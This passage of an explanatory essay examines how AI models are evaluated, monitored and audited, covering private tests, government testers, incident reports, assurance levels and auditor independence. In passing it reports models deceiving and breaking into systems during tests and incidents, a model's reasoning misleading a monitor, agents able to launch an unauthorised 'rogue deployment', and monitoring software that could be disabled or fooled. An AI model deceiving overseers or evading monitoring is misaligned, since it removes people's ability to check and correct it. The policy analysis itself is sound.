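*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how keeping tests private might affect a whole market. Six simulated developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product, while 51 groups of customers choose models partly by their published scores. Regulators, funders and the media react each month. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a test and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to what the test measured. Keeping tests private narrowed this gap for most tests but widened it for a few.

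Hiding a test's questions could make its scores less accurate if the hidden test measures the wrong mix of abilities. Suppose a model scores 90 for coding and 50 for safety, and customers care equally about both, so it is worth 70 to them. A public test that gives coding 80 per cent of the weight scores the model at 82, 12 points too high. If the private version gives coding 60 per cent, the score falls to 74 and the gap narrows to 4 points. If it gives coding 90 per cent, the score rises to 86 and the gap widens to 16.

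The simulation can't show how often this happens in reality. Dave and colleagues set the customers' needs by hand and reduced every model to six abilities. They also built in a mismatch between tests and needs, so the gap is partly an assumption. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It measures customer satisfaction, not harm to anyone else.

### Government testers and incident reports

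A government institute can make mistakes even though it has no model to sell. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had configured the July exercise incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to deceive people. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. The public knows about these errors, and the one in Zero Energy, because AISI published them.

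Incident reports can reveal behaviour that a test missed, but only if someone finds the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins mentioned earlier, after scanning about 141,000 records. It had overlooked some records, and found the fourth case, which dated from January, in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of roughly 481 million records found no further cases as serious. One of Anthropic's own models reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged in the first pass of that search, so the search could have missed cases that the model fails to recognise.

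Monitoring a model after release could catch problems sooner. OpenAI has introduced universal monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its written reasoning, and an evaluation that can block the model from internal use. But a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Developers also can't monitor models that people download and run on their own computers.

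### No fuel meter for harm

Regulators can calculate the gap between a car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road because the laboratory test and the car's fuel meter both lead to a figure in grams of CO2 per kilometre. A hacking test of an AI model produces a figure such as 3 successes in 10, but there is no agreed measure of harm in use to compare it with. That measure could be the number of attacks, the money lost or the damage that criminals could not have done without the model. Estimating that damage would require knowing what they would have done otherwise.

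Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem, because the number a company finds depends on how hard it looks. The most serious harms should also be very rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety, just as it is for a nuclear reactor.

A narrower measure may be possible. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the attacks in their exercises into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Developers could count how often their models reach each stage in tests and in ordinary use. Outside reviewers could check a sample of both. The figures would cover only one kind of misconduct, and developers would have to agree on what counts as an outsider and which tasks to include.

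## How independent would outside auditors of AI developers be?

An outside auditor could catch many of the choices that make a model look safer than it is, such as allowing too few attempts at a task. But an auditor who depends on the developer for access or income may be reluctant to look closely. The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

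Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may conduct them. That is a reason to be cautious about Desai's remedies, such as minimum qualifications for auditors, but anyone can check the gap by reading the accord.

### What an auditor would have to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they too have an interest in a larger market for audits. An audit could cover four parts of a developer's work:

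| Part | What the auditor would check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether they have dangerous abilities or hide them | Versions without safeguards, the models' written reasoning and, for more certainty, their internal workings |
| Safeguards | Whether they work, and whether customers get the version that the auditor tested | Control over each safeguard, and continuing checks on the live product |
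| Security | Whether a thief could copy a model or tamper with it | Storage and training systems, and security records |
| Internal decisions | Whether managers followed the company's safety rules | Records of decisions, incident reports and interviews with staff |

An audit that checks only one part of a company's work can mislead. A company may protect its public product well but store the model carelessly, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards. An auditor may approve the best-known model while staff use a more powerful one that the public has never seen. Findings also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse when something important changes.

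Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access, since a leak could give a rival a model or a trade secret. An auditor can work on the company's premises with monitored equipment, or in a secure computing environment that hides the model's inner workings from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company. OpenMined has tried its software for such tests with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in ordinary use. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

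### How sure could an auditor be?

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks or a few months with one system and some internal documents | Standard tests found no serious danger | Abilities that take skill to draw out, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
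| 2: Moderate | Months with several systems, internal records and staff | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret models or careful fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Years with full access to models, records and decisions | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
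| 4: Very high | Constant checks by several teams, including surprise inspections and tests of hardware | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

In January 2026 only level 1 was achievable, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it for all frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, and thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. A $5 million annual audit would cost a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold 1 per cent of its revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies.

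The audit levels describe how sure the auditor is of its conclusions. After a level 4 audit, an auditor could be almost certain that a developer had kept every promise in its safety policy, even if the policy was too weak to make the company safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards to audit against.

### What evaluators have seen and published

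At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to frontier models as any customer. Those with more access usually had a few weeks, and often only days, to run their tests. Developers negotiated a separate confidential contract with each of them, and some developers didn't name the evaluators they used. Companies often declined to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, though such training could spoil the test for later models.

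METR has gone further than most auditors to be independent of developers. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, so developers can't reward it with a higher fee. But it accepts access to models and free use of them, and developers decide whether to offer either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. It did the other three without a company's involvement, and all three covered Chinese models.

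In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval.

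The companies still had a good deal of control. Each could leave the project without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its confidential information. Each could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It disclosed all this itself, and explained that its work relies on good relationships with developers. One reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

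Gujarat's factories influenced their auditors mainly through fees, but METR's experience suggests that removing the fee isn't enough to make an auditor independent when the developer also controls access. The developer's option to withdraw without telling the public matters most. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, but the public can't draw any conclusion from a refusal it never hears about.

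In October 2026 METR also published a critical review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

None of these evaluators could stop a company from releasing or using a model. An auditor hired under the accord could refuse to give a favourable opinion, but the findings would go to a committee of the developer's own board, and customers might never see the opinion.

### Five designs and their weak points

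Brundage and colleagues would like a body similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. An AI version would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reached the same conclusion, much as the engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat.

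AI companies or audit firms could capture such a board because they employ most of the experts it would need. A government could also use it for its own purposes. Brundage and colleagues propose a board with many members from outside both industries, funding from several sources, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove members. That would help, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest persisted in accounting even after the reforms.

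They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, but don't recommend a particular one. Insurers could pay, as they do for crash tests of American cars, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, which leaves them little reason to pay for audits. A regulator could instead collect a levy from all developers and hire the auditors itself.

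*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that private regulators compete with each other. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent bank transactions, and license private firms that could show they achieved them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these firms. Hadfield and Clark think competition would produce better methods of regulation than a government could invent, while elected politicians would still choose the goals. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that would probably have to hire one of these regulators.

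Developers could choose the most lenient regulator, as European carmakers can choose a lenient approval authority. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would audit the private regulators against the required outcomes. This works if the outcomes are easy to count, as with fraudulent transactions, but disasters are rare. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year under a strict regulator and 5 per cent under a lenient one. The chance of a clean record after five years is then 95 per cent for the strict regulator and 77 per cent for the lenient one. A government that looked only at the record often could not tell them apart. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every case.

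Lawmakers could also give developers that pass an audit some protection from lawsuits. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them. If a certificate saves a developer $25 million a year in legal costs, it saves that much whether the audit was shallow or strict, and the public loses a way of holding the developer to account. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse such protection, and warn that granting broad protection in return for shallow audits would make things worse. They think the case for it is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the best precautions couldn't have prevented.

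Evaluators could work inside the companies, as Amodei's November plan proposes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a small version of this. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher could disable or fool the software with modest effort, and METR published that finding. An outsider with only a customer's access could hardly have run the same tests.

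But a member of Anthropic's staff had started that project, and a company that invites evaluators can stop inviting them. Amodei proposes putting the arrangement into law. A law wouldn't stop evaluators from growing lenient towards the people they work beside, as returning factory auditors seem to have done. Evaluators might therefore have to rotate, and they would also need an employer other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

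Government testers don't need the developers' money. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources that no private company can copy, including classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and chemical weapons, and secure computing environments. British and American government testers have found safety problems before a release, and the developers have fixed them.

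Politicians could weaken this design by cutting the testers' budget or telling them not to slow down an industry that is competing with China. Testers who depend on voluntary access also have to keep developers happy, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists. The researchers also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI, so they would leave most audits to private firms and have governments set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors.

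### Too few independent experts

All these designs need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

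Many experts own shares in AI companies, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who owns shares in a developer from leading its audit, but would let shareholders do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their holdings. They also suggest training academics as part-time auditors and having large accounting or security firms bring in specialists. Small organisations may refuse the riskiest audits because one lawsuit from a developer could ruin them, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow best practice.

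Because there are so few AI developers, an audit firm could depend heavily on each one for income, and training can't solve that problem. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its income. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord and did nothing else would get an average of almost 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. An audit firm could also take on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work, as long as it didn't sell advice to the developers it audits.

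The shortage already affects the rules. Europe's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. The shortage should give good auditors some bargaining power, because six large companies are looking for auditors in the same month. But the accord doesn't say who is qualified, so a developer that finds one auditor too demanding can hire another that knows less about AI.
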